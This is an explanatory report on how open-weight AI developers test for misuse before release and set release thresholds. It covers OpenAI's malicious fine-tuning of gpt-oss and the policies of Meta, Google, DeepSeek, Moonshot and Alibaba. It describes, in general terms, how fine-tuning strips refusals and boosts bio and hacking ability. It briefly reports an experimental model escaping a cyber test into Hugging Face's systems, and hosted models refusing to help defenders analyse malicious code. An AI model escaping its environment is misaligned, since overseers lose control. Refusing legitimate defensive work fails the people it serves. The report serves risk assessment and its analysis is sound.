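# How developers of open-weight AI models test for misuse before release

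## What publishing a model's weights changes about misuse testing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and most models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Before releasing a model, a developer may test it for misuse by measuring how much it could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Companies that keep their models on their own servers run these tests too, but people who download an open-weight model can alter it, so the model in use may differ from the one the developer tested.

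### Hosted and downloaded models

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the field by an international group of experts, defines them as the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. After that, anyone who has the numbers and a large enough computer can run the model. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A developer publishes a model card with a model to describe its uses, limits and test results. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", although most developers publish the weights but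 not the training data or training code.

A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Every request and answer therefore passes through the developer's systems, where the developer can add server-side guardrails, the filters and monitors that run around the model. Anthropic, for example, automatically screens requests to its Claude models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close the accounts behind them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Much can depend on these protections when the hosted model is among the strongest. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber capability the company had yet assigned, and it tied the release to stronger safeguards.

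The safeguards around a hosted model don't come with downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to switch it on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as valuable to release but trivial to disable. OpenAI says in its gpt-oss model card that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted products. A conscientious business may well do so, but someone planning an attack has no reason to.

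Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, still works after the model is downloaded because it changes the weights themselves. A person who downloads gpt-oss and asks it for something dangerous will usually get a refusal, even without a filter. But anyone who has the weights can also train them further. Continuing the training on a small set of new examples is called fine-tuning. Businesses often use it to teach a model their own terminology or a language it handles badly, and the same procedure can train a model to stop refusing.

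Fewer than 100 training examples are needed to reverse a model's existing protections, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Casper and colleagues found that even the defences designed to resist retraining had lasted only several hundred training steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) when people other than their inventors attacked them. Thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, they add, though they leave open whether an attacker would struggle to obtain suitable training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

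The size of the largest models offers some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that at the frontier the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because serving and retraining such models takes substantial computing power and skill. But they also point out that a single capable group can strip the refusals and republish the model, after which anyone can download the altered copy. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that have already been fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Very large models can also run on modest hardware. Meta's open-weight model of October 2026 has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop computers, although running a model takes much less computing power than retraining it.

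### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have removed the copies already on other people's machines.

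A company that hosts a model and discovers a danger after release can still tighten its filters, watch how people use the model, cut off particular customers or shut the model down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these options and concludes that every step before an open release matters more because they are missing afterward. A developer can also publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published.

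Developers who publish a model's weights have to test further ahead, because methods for getting more out of the same weights keep improving after release. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little extra training, together with longer reasoning, raised models' results well above those their developers had advertised. A company that hosts a model can repeat its misuse tests when such methods appear and change the service accordingly. The publisher of an open-weight model can also repeat its tests, but it has already made the release decision they were meant to inform.

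Developers still have substantial reasons to publish weights. Some research on how models work internally needs direct access to the parameters, which an API does not give. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims on their own copy, and a hospital or government office can run the model on its premises to keep sensitive data in the building. Open weights also help cybersecurity defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried commercial American models for its investigation, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The freedom from developer restrictions that helped Hugging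 Face would help an intruder just as much.

### Three depths of test

A misuse test can examine a model as shipped, without guardrails, or after a simulated attacker has retrained it. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a developer wants its model never to give away the endings of detective novels. It trains the model to refuse and adds a filter to the hosted version that blocks any answer naming a culprit. Its testers then write 100 questions, each asking who committed the murder in a different novel.

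Testing the model as shipped means testing it the way the developer serves it, with the refusal training in the weights and the guardrails switched on. The testers send their 100 questions to the hosted service and get two endings back. This result fairly measures what customers of the service will encounter, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, so it is weak evidence about what a downloader will get.

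In guardrail-free testing, testers put the same questions to the model with the filter removed but without retraining it. The model gives away 15 endings. In some of the other 85 cases it could name the culprit but refuses, and in others the novel never appeared in its training data, so a low score doesn't distinguish refusal from lack of knowledge. That distinction matters a great deal for an open-weight model because fine-tuning can remove the refusals in an afternoon. It matters less for a hosted model, since an ability that nobody can reach does little harm.

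In the most thorough test, the developer does what an attacker would do. The testers fine-tune a copy of the model on questions about other novels, each answered with the ending, until it stops refusing. Then they ask their 100 questions again and get 70 endings. Most of the 55 new endings were already in the weights. A few may come from the fine-tuning itself, which can make a model better at a subject as well as more willing to discuss it, and an attacker would benefit from both. The 30 endings the model still doesn't give are now much better evidence of real gaps in its knowledge. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way in biology and cybersecurity and calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

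How far to trust that last number is open to dispute. Tse and colleagues describe ordinary tests as giving a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and simulated tampering as giving a tighter upper bound. Calling the second an upper bound seems too generous, because a simulated attack shows only what one team achieved with one method and one budget. A real attacker with better data might recover 80 endings. Casper and colleagues note that results vary with fine-tuning settings, that retraining is only one of several ways to alter a model, and that the field has no standard procedure for such tests. Even the deepest test therefore gives a lower bound, though usually a much higher and more informative one than the other two. It comes closest to an upper bound when the testers are better equipped than any likely attacker. OpenAI makes roughly this argument in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025),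 where it stresses that it used its own leading training tools.

Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, affects the score at every depth. It depends heavily on the software around the model. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the "harness", the program that lets a model act as an agent by running code or opening files. In the example, a downloader could connect the model to an electronic library and have it read the last chapter. A test that leaves out such tools will understate what the downloader can do.

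Developers do not label their tests by these depths, so readers have to work out which depth a published score belongs to. OpenAI did not offer gpt-oss through its own API at release, so its tests of what it calls the "default" model were in effect run without guardrails. A developer that both hosts a model and publishes its weights could have tested it with or without guardrails, and a low score would mean something quite different in each case.

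### What developers test for, and who the developers are

Most pre-release misuse testing of language models concerns two areas: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities to measure, also covers whether a model could speed up AI research, but OpenAI did its adversarial retraining of gpt-oss only for the first two areas. Developers choose these areas for the scale of the possible harm, and choosing by how often harm occurs would produce a different list. Casper and colleagues point out that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, a harm that tests of a text model's weapons knowledge do not cover.

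Six developers account for the model families compared here. The table lists selected releases.

| Developer | Open-weight family | Selected releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, 5 August 2025 |
| Meta (US) | Llama, later Muse | Llama 3.1, July 2024; Llama 4, April 2025; Muse Glimmer, 10 August 2026; Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 |
| Google (US) | Gemma | Gemma, February 2024; Gemma 3, March 2025 |
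| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V and R series | V3, December 2024; R1, January 2025 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Qwen, August 2023; Qwen3, April 2025 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi | K2, July 2025; K3.1 Pro, announced 24 October 2026 with weights to follow |

The three American companies all keep their strongest models hosted. Google does so with Gemini, while publishing the separate Gemma family, and OpenAI does so with Astra. Meta built its reputation for openness by publishing the leading versions of Llama for anyone to download, but its newer Muse line began closed. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from its hosted Muse Spark. In October it published the far larger Muse Spark Open, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents as the leading American open-weight model. Chen (2026), in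 *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats this as a change of direction. The change is only partial, because Meta has kept the weights of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it had launched shortly before. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, explained that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, though such training can be removed.

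The Chinese developers have gone further in publishing their best models. DeepSeek released the weights of V3 and R1 when those were its strongest models. Moonshot described K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class and said it planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but in September 2025 it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, then its largest. The models these companies publish are widely used. Seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers rent access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count that Hall cites.

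## Deciding how dangerous is too dangerous to release

In the detective-novel example, the most thorough test recovered 70 endings out of 100. The developer also needs a rule for deciding from the score whether to publish the model, preferably one it wrote before it saw the score.

Such a rule can set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back, regardless of what other companies have released. Or it can be based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose the developer's threshold is 50 endings, and a rival has already published a model that gives away 68. The new model is far over the threshold, but it adds only two endings to what anyone can already download.

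### Fixed limits and comparisons

One argument for a fixed limit is that whether a model helps someone build a weapon depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other models. CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank, likewise argues that people should judge Chinese AI systems by their abilities and not just by how far they trail American ones. A model a year behind the leaders may still be good enough for an attacker, since the release of a better model doesn't make a known weapon harder to build. A limit set in advance is also harder to weaken in the week of a launch, and it still binds a company whose competitors have been reckless.

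Comparing a new model with those already released helps a developer judge whether withholding it would prevent much harm. If equally capable weights are already on thousands of computers, an attacker who can't get the new model will use an old one, so withholding the new one prevents almost no harm and loses whatever good the release would have done. Relative danger is also easier to measure than absolute danger. Testers can ask two models the same questions and see which does better, but nobody can safely run an experiment to find out how many amateurs a model would turn into successful attackers.

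For a single release, the comparative argument is hard to refute. It weakens when every developer relies on it, and it depends heavily on what the developer compares the model with. Hosted models are a poor baseline for open weights. A hosted model could score 90 on a hacking test with its guardrails off, but criminals who use the service get much less help because the guardrails are on. If another company then publishes weights that score 85, it gives attackers their first unsupervised access to comparable hacking ability, even though its model scores slightly lower than the hosted one.

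OpenAI used both approaches for gpt-oss in August 2025. It asked whether the model could reach OpenAI's threshold for dangerous capability, even after malicious fine-tuning, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It did not ask the second question about cyberattacks. Both answers were no, so OpenAI did not have to say which test would take priority if they conflicted.

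### The thresholds at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Many leading developers wrote their release rules after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, where companies promised to publish policies for managing catastrophic risks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

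The definitions behind these labels are more concrete. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Both definitions describe what somebody could do with the model rather than its rank. People can still disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help or a "reasonably" defended target.

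OpenAI applied the same thresholds to gpt-oss that it applies to its hosted models, so in practice the framework covers open-weight releases. OpenAI can release a hosted model rated High with server-side guardrails, but a High rating nearly rules out releasing an open-weight model unless OpenAI can find safeguards that an attacker cannot train away.

OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of how the company interprets its own thresholds when the evidence is uncertain. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. It treated that uncertainty as sufficient reason to act. In September it relied on stronger safeguards around the model, which it could not have done if the weights had been open.

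The current version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction. Meta begins with catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and identifies the abilities each scenario would require. It then asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out one of the scenarios. If so, Meta commits to defining, installing and validating safeguards before it goes ahead. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the risk level, usually from tests of a version of the model without safety measures.

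Meta's earlier framework used the condition that a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which no model meets if a rival's model offers the same help. Meta now asks whether the model would contribute substantially, a lower bar that several models can meet at once. It still tests each new model alongside a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', and uses the results to anticipate risks. Before Meta published weights from its newer Muse line, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company wanted to make sure open versions would not add new levels of safety risk. That sounds much more like a test of marginal risk than the framework does.

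Meta's framework applies the same standards whether a model is open, available through a controlled API or closed. Meta promises a report on risks and test results for every frontier release, open or closed, and an updated report when it moves a model from closed deployment to open release. It also wants its tests to capture the upper bound of risk, with the model connected to the software and tools "available for the proposed deployment scenario". Meta knows roughly what those tools are for a hosted product, but people who download a model can connect it to anything, so following this clause faithfully would require far more elicitation for open weights than for a chatbot.

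Google's position on open weights is less clear. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) relies on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process in which early-warning tests inform a wider analysis, which ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes that addition but finds that the framework still depends on Google's internal judgement, with little external accountability.

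Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* presents the framework as a set of protocols for the company's most advanced models, which do not include Gemma. A Gemma model weaker than the current Gemini could still reach a critical level that Gemini had passed earlier, and it is not clear that the framework's full process would apply to it. If the process did apply, publication would be hard to justify, because part of Google's response to a critical level is tighter security against theft of the weights, which makes no sense for weights that Google publishes.

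### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek published its strongest models for years before it first wrote down when it would withhold one. On the evening of 3 December 2026, it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. By the next day the file had disappeared from its website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The Chinese news site worked from copies that social media users had saved and gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or is only revising the text.

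The policy covers four domains:

- **Cyberattacks**, with the emphasis on large-scale ones.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, where the question is whether a model lowers the barriers to making, obtaining or using a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large populations or important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

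Unlike OpenAI's list, this one includes persuasion, which OpenAI handles outside its Preparedness Framework. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that DeepSeek's testers determine, in each domain, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The answer to the last question depends on how people will get the model. DeepSeek therefore decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to release the weights for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Every model DeepSeek intends to publish must also go through testing without guardrails in all four domains.

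DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed models that companies offer through an API. It does this separately for each domain (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model that is unremarkable overall but unusually good at hacking could be placed in the top tier for cyberattacks alone. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of DeepSeek's release conditions.

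| Tier | Ability in a given domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment, including guardrail-free testing |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; guardrail-free testing; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
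| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek regards as intolerable. According to 观察者网, the company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework has five types of red line across the four domains, and each type combines where the model runs, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. At L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the risk remaining after all safeguards stays far enough below the red line, and it must keep an internal record of that margin. The red lines are fixed limits in a system that otherwise ranks models against each other.

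When DeepSeek estimates the risk of a release, it records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and two quantities it calls marginal and cumulative contribution. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it does not go ahead and may instead pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

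DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts, but its permanent members all work for a company that wants to release models. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy keeps the teams that run safety evaluations organisationally independent from those that manage releases. That should help during testing, though the product team still takes part in the final vote. DeepSeek also promises to confirm in each model card that it has done the assessment, summarise the results and explain why it published the model.

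Much of this depends on judgement. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek sets no numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the margin is demanding or trivial. The tiers also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose the tests and the models used for comparison, and a model can match its rivals on one cyber benchmark but trail them on another.

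The more serious gap is that the published accounts of the policy don't mention testing a model that DeepSeek has fine-tuned as an attacker would, though they do describe tests with the server-side guardrails removed. This could affect the tier as well as the final risk estimate. If a model scores below the strongest open-weight model only because it refuses to answer, DeepSeek would place it in L1 and skip the red-line analysis, even though fine-tuning could move it into L2. Careful testers can reduce the problem, since the policy tells them to assess what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. But they have to get past the refusals to do this, and the policy as reported doesn't require them to use fine-tuning.

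### Moonshot's aim and Alibaba's silence

Moonshot has published a much shorter statement. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that when the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this limit is relative to the best existing model, so it moves when somebody builds a better one. The statement covers only cyber capability, and it expresses an aim but includes no procedure or named decision-maker.

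It is also unclear whether the frontier Moonshot refers to includes closed models or only models people can already download. If it includes closed models, Moonshot could publish weights almost as good at hacking as the best model that any American company keeps behind guardrails. Counting only downloadable models would make the aim far stricter. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, takes the stricter reading, but the scores she reports from Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws are consistent with both readings.

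K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on that test, after Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from its training. A version trained with the material solved 90.5%, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. Moonshot ranked the best closed models above K3.1 Pro. With V4.1-Flash as the benchmark, removing the material kept K3.1 Pro from advancing the open frontier, in line with Moonshot's aim.

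Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the same tasks. The company's open-weight offering therefore improved by almost 48 points in one generation without extending the frontier, because DeepSeek had already raised it. One in-house test is thin evidence about real attacks, but it shows how much a comparative rule can permit once another developer has released a similarly capable model. DeepSeek's own policy would lead to the same result. If V4.1-Flash were the strongest open-weight model in the cyber domain, a new DeepSeek model that scored 81% would belong in L1, with no red-line analysis.

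Alibaba appears to have published no rule about when it would withhold weights, though it has taken measures that such a rule might require. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, a closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters, after removing training data to limit its use in cyberattacks while keeping its defensive functions, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent recently announced cuts to their advanced models' cyberattack abilities, and 观察者网 describes these cuts as a way to ease the risks of open-weight release. In early December Alibaba published the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Keeping the largest model closed while publishing a small one is consistent with either caution or a wish to sell access to its best product. Without a written rule, outsiders can't tell which motive decided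 this or predict what Alibaba will do with its next model.

### How small steps add up

A rule that only compares a new model with those already available can let risk climb a long way, even if every developer follows it honestly. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose a test estimates how many of 100 attempted attacks would succeed if the attackers had a given model, and the best open-weight model scores 20. Every developer's rule allows it to publish a model that scores up to 5 points above the best one already available, because such a small rise adds little marginal risk. If six releases from different companies each raise the best score by 5 points, it reaches 50.

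| Release | Score | Rise over the previous best | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | – | – |
| First | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Fifth | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| Sixth | 50 | 5 | 30 |

Attackers now succeed in half of their attempts instead of a fifth. If one company had proposed to go from 20 to 50 in a single release, the rule would have blocked it. In general, if the rule allows a rise of *d* points per release and the starting score is *s*, the score can reach *s* + *nd* after *n* releases. With one release every two months, a limit of 5 points per release allows a rise of 30 points a year. Lowering that limit slows the rise, but the score can still reach the top of the scale.

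A fixed threshold of 40 would stop the sequence at the fourth release, however small the step that led there. OpenAI's High level works this way, provided that its tests put the threshold in the right place. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. These conditions are substantial, but the last is a judgement about marginal risk. If a less careful company published the 40-point model, OpenAI could argue that a 41-point model adds very little.

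Whether Meta's framework would detect the increase depends on the baseline for "substantially contribute". If attackers without AI succeed in 10 of 100 attempts, the fourth model adds 30 successes compared with no AI, which is surely substantial, but only 5 compared with the third model. The framework's scenarios suggest using the no-AI baseline, but its reference class of comparable models makes it easy to use the third model instead. Google's critical capability levels, like OpenAI's thresholds, don't change when a competitor releases a model, so they would stop the fourth model's release if Google set a level at 40 successes and applied it to Gemma.

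DeepSeek's policy guards against a series of small steps better than its comparative tiers suggest. Suppose the leading closed model scores 60 and the red line is at 40. Each of the six models beats the best open-weight model before it, so if DeepSeek were the developer, each would fall into L2 and need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. By the fourth release, the analysis should show that the risk has reached the red line. The explicit requirement for a safety margin applies only at L3, but DeepSeek's general commitment not to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable should be enough to stop that release.

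The policy is weaker when other companies take the steps. If they have already published all six models, the strongest open-weight model scores 50, so a DeepSeek model that scores 49 belongs in L1 and needs no red-line analysis, even though it is 9 points over the red line. DeepSeek would be partly right to reply that attackers already have something better. But the new model might run on cheaper computers or work better in other languages, and either would help attackers for whom the 50-point model was not useful. The L3 boundary also moves as closed models improve. A model that scores 62 needs a documented safety margin when the best closed model scores 60, but once the best closed model reaches 80, the same model counts as L2 and that explicit requirement no longer applies.

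DeepSeek's record of cumulative contribution could close this gap, because it covers the total rise as well as the latest increase. But the accounts of the policy give no limit on the total, so the committee could note a large rise and still approve the release.

Moonshot's aim can be read in two ways, with opposite results. If Moonshot means the frontier of open-weight models, the aim allows no increase, and the level would stay at 20 if every developer followed it. That is stricter than any of the thresholds, and perhaps too strict to last, because it would forbid the first harmless step as well as the sixth. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could go from 20 to 59 in a single release.

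A developer can keep the advantages of comparison and still prevent the climb by freezing the baseline. It would compare every new model with the tools that existed on a fixed date, even after a rival published something stronger. OpenAI's biology threshold does this by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline. In the hypothetical case, a rule that allowed a rise of at most 15 points over the original 20 would pass the first three models and stop the fourth. The drawback is that once stronger models from elsewhere are in wide use, the rule still forbids a release that would add almost nothing to what they already provide. OpenAI's exception for reckless competitors is meant for that situation, and DeepSeek avoids it by letting L1 rise with the market.

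## Retraining a model as an attacker would: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

To apply its release rules to gpt-oss, OpenAI needed to know how the model would perform if an attacker retrained it, so it did the retraining itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google and Meta, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these refusal rates describe only the model as released.

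The researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, using a version from shortly before release. The model card reports tests of the release version, so its scores don't exactly match the paper's.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The attacker in the study knows machine learning well, can collect specialist training data and can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing. The attacker also has good software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wallace and colleagues assume that this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one.

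That seven-figure budget is generous. OpenAI puts the original training of gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker with that budget could come close to paying for the computing used to train the whole model, so they would probably be limited more by skill and data than by money. However, the budget is an assumption about the attacker, and Wallace and colleagues don't report what their own training runs cost.

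Testing with such a skilled attacker is relevant even though OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, because a novice can download a copy that a more capable group has altered. Wallace and colleagues also point out that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their training data, so using it helps them estimate the most that a novice could gain.

An attacker might train away gpt-oss's refusals, or go further and improve the model's abilities in a dangerous field. The second could also happen by accident when somebody trains the model for ordinary science or security work. OpenAI tried both, using the same reinforcement learning software it uses for its own reasoning models and the highest reasoning setting on gpt-oss. It published only a general description of the method and kept the retrained weights private.

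### Biology: refusals, a browser and extra training

The researchers first gave gpt-oss an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and with modest tuning it kept its scores on general science questions. Testing this version separately helps show how much of the later improvement came from willingness to answer and how much from new ability.

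OpenAI then trained the model to use a web browser while reasoning, because its earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on biology risk tests. The training data combined public biology question sets, material from OpenAI's own experts and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In early experiments, the model had trailed human experts the most at finding such mistakes.

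Four internal tests measured the result. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things that specialists know but rarely write down. In the long-form test, the model writes answers on sensitive subjects, and another model grades them against an expert rubric. ProtocolQA gives the model a description of a failed experiment, based on a published laboratory procedure, and the model must say how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote up from their own laboratory work. These procedures are not available online, so a model cannot have memorised them.

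Wallace and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as shipped | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
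| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human expert baseline | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The long-form questions give the study's clearest example of how misleading a test of the released version can be. The shipped gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer them. After the researchers removed the refusals, it scored 62.5, three times the expert baseline, without any biology training. On the other three tests, the shipped model hardly refused because the questions are harmless stand-ins for the skills that matter, and removing refusals changed little. The ProtocolQA score fell by four points, which may be noise.

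Browsing produced nearly all of the gain on tacit knowledge. The biology training, which needed expert data, added only 0.3 to 4.6 points per test. Most of the improvement therefore came from steps that a much poorer attacker than the one OpenAI assumed could afford. The first step, removing the model's refusals, is already common. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts hundreds of published gpt-oss versions altered this way. These copies may not match the scores in the table, because cheaper methods may damage a model's abilities in ways that OpenAI's careful training avoided.

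The main comparison was with OpenAI o3, a hosted model. The retrained gpt-oss scored 11 points lower than o3 on ProtocolQA, 6.5 points lower on TroubleshootingBench, and about the same on the other two tests. The sources disagree about which model did better on tacit knowledge, but the gap is too small to affect the argument. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss scored one point higher, while the scores in the table put o3 about one point ahead, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 first.

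SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests of biological knowledge. On average, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the models longer tasks and had people probe them by hand. Overall, it judged gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth, according to OpenAI.

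The researchers also tried running the model many times on each question and taking the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores.

### Hacking: training on capture-the-flag exercises

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, competition exercises where players break into a deliberately vulnerable program or decode a file to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". These suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether the model found the right string. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, mostly of high-school and university difficulty, and saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model worked in an isolated computer environment with standard security tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites that discussed the challenges so the model couldn't look up solutions, and they saw no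 cheating.

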